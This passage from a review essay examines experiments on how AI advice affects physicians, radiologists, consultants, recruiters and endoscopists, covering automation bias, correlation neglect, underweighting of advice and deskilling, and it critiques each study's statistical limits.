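The average physician treated about 11 of the "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated, which allowed a fair comparison, yet still believed that the drug worked moderately well for them. So this time a shortage of untreated patients can't fully explain the mistake. Vinas and colleagues point to a known error called a *causal illusion*, in which people overrate a treatment because they often see recovery follow it. At the experiment's rates, a physician would see about 16 "highly sensitive" patients recover after taking the drug, but only about eight "less sensitive"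 ones. A physician who counted these recoveries and ignored those without the drug would conclude that the AI was right.

Neither experiment had a group without AI labels, so they can't show how much better the physicians would have done alone. People overrate useless treatments even without AI, and even the label "less sensitive" implies that the drug does something. The AI clearly caused the difference between the two sets of patients, because they were identical apart from the label. In the second experiment, this difference was 20 points in perceived effectiveness and 41 percentage points in the share of patients treated.

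The physicians knew nothing about the invented disease, and nobody told them that the AI was untested. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that it can be reasonable in that position to defer to a classification system, as doctors do with clinical guidelines. This explains the early decisions better than it explains the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

The result also limits what we can expect from feedback, which the re-examination of the 106 pooled experiments linked to better use of AI explanations. Participants in those studies learned the correct answer, but physicians often learn only whether a patient recovered. A recovery doesn't show whether the treatment caused it or whether the AI was right.

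### Certified software that neither helped nor harmed

All of these experiments concentrate on an AI's mistakes. The ALLIANCE trial instead tested Prof. Valmed, a language model certified for sale in the European Union for medical use, on difficult cases and used whatever answers it gave, right or wrong. Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues reported the trial in a 2026 medRxiv preprint, which Yesil Science summarised in *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026).

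The 82 physicians worked at seven hospitals in Germany and Norway, and only about a quarter were rheumatologists. They tried to diagnose three patients from published reports, each with a rare inflammatory disease, first from their own knowledge and then again with help. One group used Prof. Valmed. The other could use any source except a language model, according to the trial's entry in Veeva's *evaluation of a retrieval augmented large language model as a diagnostic copilot*.

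The share of correct first-choice diagnoses rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the software and from 23.3% to 35.0% with ordinary sources. However, the software's users took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 in the other group, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026).

Prof. Valmed working alone was also right 33.3% of the time, which was better than physicians working from memory and about level with physicians who could look things up. Whether it counts as a weaker advisor therefore depends on whether "unaided" physicians are allowed to look things up. A test that compared the software only with memory would have shown a gain of 11 points, although a textbook or a search engine helped just as much.

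The trial is only weak evidence that the software did no harm. Each group made about 120 diagnoses, so the trial could easily have missed a true difference of ten points in either direction. Kremer and colleagues also found signs of substantial overreliance and little underreliance. If physicians mostly adopted the software's answer, that would explain why they scored the same as it did. Their average confidence rose from 39% to 57% while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%, so they were more overconfident after using the software. The same happened in the group with ordinary sources, so the effect doesn't seem specific to AI.

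Physicians can also gain little from an advisor that is much more accurate than they are. Sánchez describes an earlier trial in which 50 American physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In ALLIANCE, the advisor was only about as accurate as the physicians, so they may have used it fully and still gained nothing.

### What planted errors can and can't measure

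Planting errors in an AI's suggestions is a sensible way to study how doctors respond to rare mistakes. If a system is wrong once in 50 cases, researchers would otherwise need thousands of readings to see enough of them. An experiment with many planted errors measures how susceptible doctors are to a wrong suggestion, but the AI's net effect on their decisions also depends on how often it errs in practice.

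Jabbour and colleagues' results allow a rough calculation of that net effect. If a share q of patients receive predictions like those of the biased models and the rest receive standard ones, then

change in accuracy = 2.9 × (1 − q) − 11.3 × q

This is zero when q is about 0.20, so clinicians would gain on average from a system biased for fewer than one patient in five and lose from one biased for more. With explanations, the limit rises to about one in three, because they slightly increased the benefit of the standard model and slightly reduced the harm of the biased ones.

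However, an average gain can hide harm to one group of patients. A model that wrongly detects pneumonia in very old patients keeps making its errors in the same group. If 10% of patients are over 80, the formula gives an average gain of about 1.5 points, even though care for the over-80s gets worse by 11 points.

Sánchez objects that the error rate in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, 12 wrong suggestions in 40, is far above that of systems in clinical use. The objection is fair against applying the figures directly to screening, but some systems in use have been very inaccurate. The same review describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which hundreds of American hospitals had adopted before anyone evaluated it independently. The model missed two thirds of cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

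False alarms can be common even when a detector is fairly accurate, because most patients are healthy. Kim and colleagues take the case of aneurysm software with a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%, used where 2% of people have an aneurysm. In 1,000 scans it would raise about 18 true alarms and 162 false ones, so only one alarm in ten would be real. (Kim and colleagues put it at one in nine, which seems to be the ratio of true alarms to false ones.)

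The software led inexperienced radiologists to recommend follow-up for an extra 12 of 30 false alarms. At that rate, 162 false alarms per 1,000 patients would lead to about 65 extra follow-up examinations. With the rise in their sensitivity from 69% to 100%, the radiologists would also find about six more aneurysms, or fewer if the software missed some. Whether finding them justifies the extra examinations depends on how dangerous those aneurysms are, which accuracy doesn't measure.

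The calculation assumes that radiologists would respond to alarms in a clinic as they did in the experiment, which is doubtful. In the experiment, false alarms were about as common as real findings. A radiologist who saw nine false alarms for every real one might soon start to ignore all of them. With a very reliable system, months of correct suggestions could instead leave a doctor less prepared for a wrong one than ten correct suggestions did in the experiment. The acceptance rate an experiment measures may therefore hold only for the error rate the researchers chose.

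The kind of error also matters. Kim and colleagues used mistakes that real software had made on vessels that look like aneurysms. A researcher who assigns a wrong category to a mammogram may pick a case that doctors usually get right, so they have a lot of accuracy to lose. Real systems may fail more often on cases that doctors also find hard. In the earlier formula, this means doctors have less accuracy to lose, but they may also find it harder to recognise a wrong suggestion on these cases.

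Experiments with planted errors also can't show by themselves that the problem is specific to machines. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same incorrect advice, believing it came from either an AI or a human expert. It lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This fits older research on advice, in which people gave weight even to advisors they had reason to doubt.

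### Does experience protect doctors?

Kim and colleagues' experiment provides the best evidence that experience makes doctors less susceptible to wrong AI suggestions. False alarms from the AI had a large effect on radiologists with less than a year in the field, a smaller and non-significant effect on qualified radiologists, and no visible effect on qualified neuroradiologists. But there were only three people at each level, so one unusually cautious or trusting radiologist could have changed the pattern.

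Dratsch and colleagues had more participants and found that experience gave only partial protection. Their very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience according to RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, still rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong. They were less inclined than the other radiologists to follow a suggestion that made an image look too suspicious, averaging 1.2 on the researchers' scale for this tendency, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 4.0 for the inexperienced. The study had no unaided readings, so we can't tell how much of this difference came from resisting bad advice and how much from being better at reading mammograms.

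The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments had worked for 11 to 13 years on average, and the AI's labels misled them much as they had misled members of the public in an earlier version of the study. The two findings are compatible if experience helps mainly by letting doctors check an answer for themselves. A neuroradiologist has seen many vessel loops and can recognise one whatever the software marks. The disease in the experiments was invented, so the physicians had only general caution to rely on, which evidently didn't protect them from the wrong labels.

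In the trial in Pakistan, 20 hours of training in the use of AI did not make physicians immune to wrong AI suggestions. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. The same researchers have since tested warning cues with 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

Two other findings also suggest that seniority can't be relied on. The readers who missed more cancers with the early breast-screening software were experienced, and Berger and colleagues found that strong and weak performers didn't differ systematically in how they used advice. Neither result directly contradicts the aneurysm study, because Berger and colleagues compared people by performance rather than years of experience, and the breast-screening readers were responding to missing marks, not false alarms.

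Experienced doctors may also follow advice they don't believe. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to order a follow-up when the software reported a finding, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm, because of the possible legal consequences. Another said the software's findings unsettle the doctors who refer patients, so a radiologist has to justify disagreeing with the software. Nobody could sue over the readings in the experiment, but in a hospital, an expert who recognises a false alarm might still send the patient for another scan.

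## Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper first released in 2023, gave radiologists the real predictions of an AI that was more accurate than most of them. In most experiments on wrong suggestions, by contrast, researchers decided where the AI would fail. On average, the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses. The researchers conclude that radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had just examined. Counting shared evidence twice is a particular danger with weak advisors because it can make people less accurate even if they know exactly how accurate the AI is.

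### The chest X-ray experiment

The 227 radiologists came from companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals and from a hospital group in Vietnam. Each judged 50 or 60 patients from a pool of 324 past cases at Stanford's hospital. The AI was CheXpert, which Stanford researchers had trained on more than 224,000 chest X-rays. It uses only the image and gives a probability for each possible finding. The patient's history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

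Radiologists judged X-rays alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's history, and with both. Most of them (159) saw each patient once, 15 in each condition. Another 33 judged 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient, so that the researchers could see how each radiologist's view of a patient changed. The remaining 35 judged 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. Beforehand, all of the radiologists saw 50 examples of the AI's predictions and had to answer correctly that the AI did not use the patient's history.

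Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the study used the judgments of five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai as the correct answers. They estimated probabilities for every patient from the X-ray and the history, and a finding counted as present if their average was above 50%. Participants gave their own probability on a slider, and their error was the distance between that probability and 1 if the finding was present, or 0 if it was absent. A radiologist who gave 30% for a finding that was present was off by 0.7. The main results cover two broad findings, unusually dense areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

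With the X-ray alone, the average error was 0.226. The patient's history reduced it by 0.009, or 4%. The AI's predictions increased it by 0.003, which was not statistically significant. Seeing those predictions moved the radiologists' own probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's, so they had not ignored it. Some participants could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, but the bonus made no significant difference.

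To compare the AI with individual radiologists, Agarwal and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen patient with a given finding gets a higher probability than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own reports would have scored 0.88, so the radiologists had some useful information that the AI lacked. The AI was weaker on some findings, outperforming only 42% of radiologists at detecting fluid in the lungs and 43% at detecting a collapsed lung.

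The AI's lead over radiologists depends on whose judgement is the standard. When the researchers replaced the five experts with the average unaided judgement of the other participants, the AI outperformed only 43% of radiologists if those participants had seen the history and 48% if they had not. By these two standards, the AI's predictions made radiologists who had no history slightly worse, by 0.008 and 0.019. A standard made from unaided colleagues probably favours unaided judgement, since colleagues tend to share errors. When the researchers used the experts' average probability without converting it to a yes or no, the AI reduced the error by 0.006. The AI's average effect was therefore close to zero, and whether it helped or hurt depended on the scoring.

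The benefit of the history is also less certain than it first appears. The experts who set the standard had seen the history, so radiologists who also saw it were likely to agree with them more. When participants who had seen only the X-ray set the standard, the history brought no improvement.

### Helpful and harmful predictions

The average effect of almost zero combines gains and losses. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a finding a probability below 20%. They did worse when the AI was unsure, with predictions between roughly 20% and 60%. Radiologists who used the predictions correctly would not lose accuracy in either range.

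The AI also appeared to help radiologists who had been unsure and to harm those who had been confident that a finding was absent. Some of this difference may arise because radiologists vary from one reading to the next, even without AI. Most findings are absent, so a radiologist who gives a probability near zero is usually right, and a second reading can easily be worse but hardly better. Grouping cases by the AI's prediction avoids this problem, so the harm from uncertain AI predictions is the more reliable result.

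*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) used data from 140 of the participants to examine which radiologists the AI helped and which it hurt. Error was measured on a scale from 0 to 100, across 15 findings. The AI's effect ranged from reducing error by 1.4 points to increasing it by 1.3 points, while the radiologists' unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

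Neither years of experience, nor a specialty in chest radiology, nor earlier use of AI tools reliably predicted which radiologists would gain from the AI. Unaided skill didn't predict it either. Yu and colleagues found a strong association between lower skill and greater improvement when they measured both on the same cases, but regression to the mean makes the AI seem to help weak radiologists most in such a comparison. The association was no longer statistically significant when they measured skill and improvement on separate cases.

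The size of the AI's errors did matter. Less accurate predictions brought smaller gains, and inaccurate ones made radiologists perform worse, across all findings combined and on half of the individual findings. This makes it hard to protect a hospital from a weak AI just by choosing experienced staff.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data on all 227 radiologists and qualified this result. The score was the share of yes-or-no judgements that agreed with the experts, which rose from 90.1% without AI to 90.6% with it. Radiologists gained more if they had lower unaided accuracy or if their confidence matched their accuracy better, with the other trait held equal. A difference of one standard deviation in either trait was associated with a difference of 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points in the gain. The result for confidence narrowly misses significance if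 every radiologist counts equally (p = 0.054), but it suggests that knowing how often one is right may be more useful than being right more often.

### Underweighting and correlation neglect

Agarwal and colleagues describe how a radiologist revises a probability after seeing the AI's prediction. Their equation is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 40% corresponds to odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67:

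new odds = (own odds)^d × (AI factor)^b

The AI factor measures the strength of the evidence in the AI's prediction. A factor above 1 makes the finding more likely, and one below 1 makes it less likely. A radiologist who combines the evidence perfectly uses the correct factor and has b = d = 1. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist underweights the AI relative to their own judgement.

Correlation neglect is a mistake about the factor itself. Suppose 15% of patients have a finding and the AI gives one patient a probability of 30%. The odds rise from 0.18 to 0.43, so the factor seems to be 2.4. A radiologist who had put the probability at 40% would multiply odds of 0.67 by 2.4 and arrive at 62%.

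That would be correct if the AI's prediction came from separate evidence. But it comes from the same X-ray, and the radiologist has already taken any suspicious shadow into account. The radiologist should instead compare the prediction with the AI's predictions for other patients they would put at 40%. If the AI usually predicts more than 30% for such patients when they have the finding, a prediction of 30% is evidence against the finding, and the radiologist should lower their own estimate.

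The radiologists behaved much as this example suggests. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their probabilities on average, but they should have lowered them. In the best-fitting version of the equation, radiologists neglect the correlation, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. At those weights, the radiologist in the example moves from 40% to 47% instead of 62%. Correlation neglect still pushes the radiologist in the wrong direction, but underweighting makes the shift much smaller.

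Underweighting alone can't cause this kind of harm. A radiologist who uses the correct factor but gives it too little weight moves in the right direction but not far enough. Whenever the AI changes that radiologist's decision, the new decision is the one that someone who used the same information perfectly would make. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for d = 1. They also prove that correlation neglect can make decisions worse no matter how much weight the AI gets.

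The evidence for correlation neglect is indirect, because it rests on which equation best fits the radiologists' answers. The researchers also had not registered this analysis in advance. They tested an alternative explanation, that fear of liability makes radiologists willing to raise a probability but not to lower it. That explanation fits less well, since radiologists did lower their probabilities when the AI was confident that a finding was absent.

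It is less certain that radiologists underweighted the AI. When the researchers first corrected the radiologists' unaided reports for being systematically too high or too low, the estimates became b = 0.60 and d = 0.64. The version with correlation neglect still fitted best, but in these estimates radiologists gave the AI almost as much weight as their own judgement.

### How a repeated test lowers accuracy

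An invented example shows how correlation neglect can make someone less accurate on average. Two tests measure the same quantity. Their errors are independent, each with a variance of 1, and nobody has any other information. The human averages both tests, which gives an error variance of 0.5. The AI uses only the first test, so its error variance is 1. It is less accurate than the human and has no information the human lacks.

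The human knows both variances but believes that the AI's errors are independent of their own. If that were true, the human's estimate would deserve two thirds of the weight and the AI's one third. The human therefore calculates

final estimate = 2/3 × (first test + second test)/2 + 1/3 × first test
= 2/3 × first test + 1/3 × second test

The error variance is now (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9, or about 0.56, which is 11% higher than before, because the human has counted the first test twice. The human should have given the AI no weight, even though they were right about how accurate it is.

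The table compares this with an AI that uses a third test, which the human has not seen. In the last row, the human also underweights the AI, treating it as a quarter as precise as it is.

| Error variance of the final estimate | AI repeats the first test | AI uses a third test |
|---|---|---|
| Human ignores the AI | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Human treats the AI as independent | 0.556 | 0.333 |
| Human treats it as independent but underweights it | 0.506 | 0.407 |

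Underweighting loses much of the benefit of the third test, but it removes almost all of the harm from the repeated one. Psychologists found long before AI that people discount advice, and this habit may therefore protect them when they ignore correlation between pieces of evidence.

That protection might weaken as people get used to a system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned how reliable the software was, or the software may have improved. But if they had just become less sceptical while still treating the software as an independent opinion, they would have moved from the last row of the table towards the middle one.

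### When a weak AI does harm

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, turned this reasoning into a general model. It divides the effect of advice into two parts:

benefit of advice = marginal value of the AI − behavioural penalty

The *marginal value* is how much a perfect decision-maker who knows what the human knows would gain from also seeing the AI's output. The *behavioural penalty* is how much the human loses by using the two sources imperfectly. Advice makes the human's decisions worse when the penalty is larger than the marginal value. In the table, an AI that repeats the first test has a marginal value of zero and a penalty of 0.056. An AI with a third test has a marginal value of 0.167 and a penalty of 0.074 from underweighting, which leaves a benefit of 0.093.

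The value an AI adds to a person's judgment can be very different from its value when used alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them flags a patient, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If both do and their errors are independent, it is 83%. But if the AI always flags the same patients as the doctor, its agreement adds no information, and the probability is still 6.5%. A doctor who assumes their errors are independent would believe it is 83%.

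Amin and colleagues measure *overlap* as the share of the AI's information that the human already has. It was 1 when the AI repeated the first test and 0 when it used a third test. They assume that the human neglects this overlap but makes no other mistake.

Their result is easiest to derive by counting tests. Suppose the human has n tests, the AI has a tests, and s of those are the same. The human in effect adds up all n + a results and divides by n + a, so the shared tests count twice. Doubling the weight of a test quadruples its contribution to the variance, which gives

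error variance = (n + a + 2s) / (n + a)²

The human's variance without the AI is 1/n. Comparing the two shows that the AI does harm when

a < n × (2 × overlap − 1)

If the overlap is a half or less, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so even a very weak AI helps. If the overlap is three quarters, the AI does harm when it has fewer than half as many tests as the human. The table shows this for a human with 16 tests, whose error variance without the AI is 0.0625.

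| Tests the AI has | Tests shared with the human | AI alone | Human with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.2500 | 0.0650 (worse than alone) |
| 8 | 6 | 0.1250 | 0.0625 (no change) |
| 12 | 9 | 0.0833 | 0.0587 (better than alone) |

All of these AIs are weaker than the human, and the human makes the same mistake with each. The strongest one still helps because it adds three new tests, which improve the human's decisions more than counting the other nine twice harms them.

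If people also know something before any testing, such as how common a disease is, the threshold rises. *Precision* is 1 divided by the variance, and the AI helps only if

AI's precision > (human's precision + precision of prior knowledge) × (2 × overlap − 1)

This creates three regimes:

- **Low overlap (below a half).** The AI helps however weak it is. Eventually it becomes so accurate that it does better alone than with a human who misuses it.
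- **Intermediate overlap.** A weak AI harms the human until it passes the threshold. The pair then does better than either the human or the AI alone, until the AI becomes accurate enough to do better by itself.
- **High overlap.** The threshold is higher than the human's own precision, so no AI weaker than the human can help. Once the AI is the stronger party, letting it decide alone is best.

The boundary between intermediate and high overlap depends on how much people know in advance. It is three quarters if prior knowledge is as precise as the human's own information. With no prior knowledge, the high-overlap regime disappears, as in the examples with tests.

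The harm in this model is always small. Error variance rises by at most one eighth, which raises the typical error by about 6%. This maximum occurs when the overlap is complete and the AI's precision is a third of the combined precision of the human's information and prior knowledge. Correlation neglect alone therefore probably doesn't explain the large losses in some of the medical experiments. People can lose much more by overestimating how accurate an AI is, but Amin and colleagues assume that people don't make this mistake.

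Underweighting the AI makes harm less likely as well as smaller. If the human treats the AI as a quarter as precise as it is, then by the same algebra a weak AI does harm only if the overlap exceeds seven eighths, instead of one half. Radiologists who underweight the AI could therefore neglect the correlation and still lose little or nothing on average, while doing worse on particular kinds of cases.

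The rule about marginal value and penalty holds for squared errors and some related measures, but not for a simple count of right and wrong answers. The thresholds need stronger assumptions: the human is estimating a number, all errors follow a bell curve with no consistent bias, and the human knows their own accuracy and the AI's. Amin and colleagues also assume that overlap stays roughly constant as an AI improves. This is plausible if the AI keeps drawing at random from the same pool of information, but not if it gains a new source, such as sound recordings of a patient's breathing.

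Amin and colleagues did not test the model experimentally, and they leave measuring overlap to future work. The X-ray experiment supports their premise that people neglect correlation, as do earlier laboratory studies. But it used a single AI and did not measure overlap as the model defines it, so it can't confirm the thresholds. Agarwal and colleagues advise giving most cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone. They base this advice on how accurate each arrangement was in their data, so it doesn't depend on the thresholds.

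## Consultants, recruiters and endoscopists who leaned on AI

The calculations so far hold a person's own accuracy fixed and measure how well they combine their judgment with the advice. But people with an AI at hand may examine a case less carefully, and people who use one for months may get worse at working without it. People usually cite three studies as evidence for this. The first shows a large loss on a single problem. The other two support weaker conclusions than people often draw from them.

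### Consultants with a problem that GPT-4 got wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, first released as a working paper in 2023, reports an experiment with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. One group of 373 had to recommend which of its brands a company should invest in, using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. The researchers chose a problem that GPT-4 would tend to get wrong.

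Among consultants who worked without AI, 84.5% recommended the right brand, compared with 70% of those who could use GPT-4 and 60% of those who could use it after a short training in how to write prompts. Overall, consultants with access to GPT-4 were about 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

Unlike many of the medical experiments, this one had an unaided group, so it shows that consultants did worse with GPT-4 than without it. If GPT-4 had always recommended the wrong brand, it would have misled about 17% of the untrained consultants who would otherwise have been right, and about 29% of the trained ones. The training may have made consultants more confident in GPT-4, or better at getting persuasive answers out of it. But if the three groups were about equal in size, each had only about 125 people, so a 10-point difference between two of them could be chance, though there is no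 sign that the training protected anyone.

Graders also gave higher marks to the written recommendations of consultants who used GPT-4, even when the recommendations were wrong. A manager who judged the work by how well it was argued would have been less likely to notice a mistake.

The other 385 consultants did 18 small tasks that suited GPT-4, all part of developing and marketing a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% better. Consultants who had scored in the lower half on an earlier test improved by 43%, and those in the upper half by 17%.

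The experiment doesn't show how often consultants face problems where using GPT-4 makes their answers worse. All 373 people worked on the same problem, so the 19-point figure applies to that problem and not to consulting in general. It is also unclear whether the consultants stopped analysing the data themselves, or analysed it and then gave up the right answer because of GPT-4's output.

Newer models overtook GPT-4 long ago and can do many tasks that it could not, so a current model might well pick the right brand. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews how quickly this happened. On a test of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. Within about a year, the best models had passed the experts.

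The same review gives reasons to think that AI still has weak spots and that users have trouble seeing them. The boundary can depend on a task's length as well as its subject. In one comparison of AI agents with human experts in AI research, the best agents scored about four times as high when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high when both had 32. Those agents are now old, and the length of the tasks that AI can complete has since grown rapidly, so someone who learned the boundary from them would now misplace it. Users also could not rely on the models' stated confidence to spot errors. A 2024 study found that language models mostly reported confidence of 80–100%, whether or not they were right.

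Later experiments, such as the 2025 trial with physicians in Pakistan, have also found that people follow a model when it is wrong. But the researchers planted the errors in that trial, so it doesn't show where a newer model fails by itself.

### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, asked whether people put in less effort when their AI is good. He hired 181 professional recruiters on an online freelance platform, at an average of about $40 an hour plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew how good each applicant was at mathematics.

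Recruiters worked with no AI, or with one that was right about 75% of the time, right about 85% of the time, or almost perfect. The 85% AI was the best of the algorithms that about 400 software engineers had written for an earlier experiment, and the 75% AI combined two middling ones. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They practised on 12 applications, learning after each whether they had been right, then reviewed the 32 that counted.

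Each AI's figure in the table is the average for recruiters without AI plus the estimated effect of that AI. The figures exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Almost perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
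| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI made more correct decisions than those with the 85% AI, but the one-point difference was far from significant (p = 0.52). The case for the worse AI depends on the second measure, which also gives credit for being confident when right and unsure when wrong. On that measure, recruiters with the 75% AI scored about 0.2 points higher, which was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on which recruiter characteristics the analysis adjusts for).

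No group of recruiters did worse than the one without AI. Recruiters with the better AI scored about two points higher than those with no AI, although the difference wasn't significant. Popular accounts sometimes get this comparison wrong. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, according to which recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions than those with "low-quality AI or no AI at all".

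Both AIs were also more accurate than the recruiters. A recruiter who followed every recommendation of the better AI would have been right 85% of the time, so overruling it lowered the recruiters' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Collins concludes that the recruiters deferred to the AI too little, and that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI and opened about as much information, so the figures for effort don't show that the better AI made them careless. The figures are better evidence that the worse AI slowed recruiters down. Those who had it took ten seconds longer per application without opening significantly more information, and may have been puzzling over recommendations they disagreed with.

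Another result is weak evidence of blind trust because it is hard to interpret. Recruiters apparently followed the better AI in 74% of cases and the worse one in 53%. With only two options, anyone who doesn't follow the AI picks the opposite, so we can use these rates and the accuracy figures to calculate how often recruiters followed wrong recommendations. They followed about 48% of the better AI's wrong recommendations but only 5% of the worse one's. Recruiters working alone were wrong in 28% of cases, so their own mistakes would normally lead them to agree with more than 5% of wrong recommendations. Either they were extraordinarily good at spotting the worse AI's errors, or the measure of following captures something other than simple agreement.

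According to Dell'Acqua, the worse AI mainly helped experienced recruiters. It raised the share of correct decisions by 3.1 percentage points among those who said they had considerable experience, compared with 0.4 points among the rest. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first is only marginally significant. He also writes that recruiters learned to work better with the worse AI, but its estimated benefit was the same in both halves of the scored applications, so any learning must have happened during practice.

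### How a reputation can do more harm than errors

The idea behind the experiment is more persuasive than its results. In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter sees the AI's recommendation and, because examining the application properly takes effort, does so only if the recommendation seems likely enough to be wrong. A more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes, but the recruiter also checks its recommendations less often, which can make the final decisions worse overall.

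Whether a recruiter checks a case depends on how accurate they *think* the AI is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person who examines a case properly is right 90% of the time, and that they consider the effort worthwhile only if it raises their accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. They will then examine the case only if they believe the AI is right less than 80% of the time.

| AI's real accuracy | What the person believes | Examines the case? | Final accuracy |
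|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | Yes | 90% |
| 85% | 85% | No | 85% |
| 75% | 85% | No | 75% |

In this model, replacing the 75% AI with a better one lowers accuracy by 5 points because the person stops checking. Keeping the 75% AI but praising it too highly lowers accuracy by 15 points. The person may still be content because they save effort, while the employer or the patient bears the extra mistakes. The model also implies that people who underrate an AI make better decisions, since they check more.

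All this holds only if careful work makes the person more accurate than the AI. Dell'Acqua's model assumes that someone who makes the effort is always right, which he acknowledges is a simplification. The recruiters in his experiment were right only 72.3% of the time on their own, so working harder was unlikely to make them more accurate than an AI that was right 85% of the time. The danger is greater for a skilled professional with a weaker AI, because that person's effort improves decisions more.

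The experiment also cannot show whether reputation or accuracy made the difference, because Dell'Acqua changed both together. Recruiters with the better AI read that it had performed "very well", had made "a few" mistakes and was right in the "vast majority" of cases. Recruiters with the worse AI read "well", "some" and "large majority" instead. Collins points out that any of these words, or the percentages, could have affected the recruiters. He suspects that the percentages did nothing, and proposes repeating the experiment with the descriptions mixed. If recruiters became more careful when the 85% AI had the more modest description, a company could keep its better AI and describe it that way.

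The older research on advice is better evidence that descriptions matter, but it measured how much weight people gave to advice, not how carefully they examined the case themselves.

### Endoscopists on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera and removes *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen as the doctor works.

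*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial, so the AI was active on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

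The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

The doctors may have come to rely on the AI and searched less well without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused, and cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on. Mammogram readers might similarly have searched less carefully once they had software to rely on.

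But a comparison of two periods can't separate the effect of the AI from anything else that changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas in ways that age and sex don't capture. The doctors may also have been more hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to check this.

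The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, which was also below the 28.4% from before the AI arrived, though not significantly so after adjustment. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, similar systems raised the rate by about 8 points. Detection was therefore lower than expected both with and without AI, which could be because the later patients had fewer adenomas or because the doctors had become less careful in general.

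Chance may also have played a part. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women among the 19 doctors, and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men. The women, who started with an unusually high rate, therefore account for about two thirds of the overall fall. The centre with the highest initial rate also had the largest fall. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the same problem that weakened the claim about the best mammogram readers.

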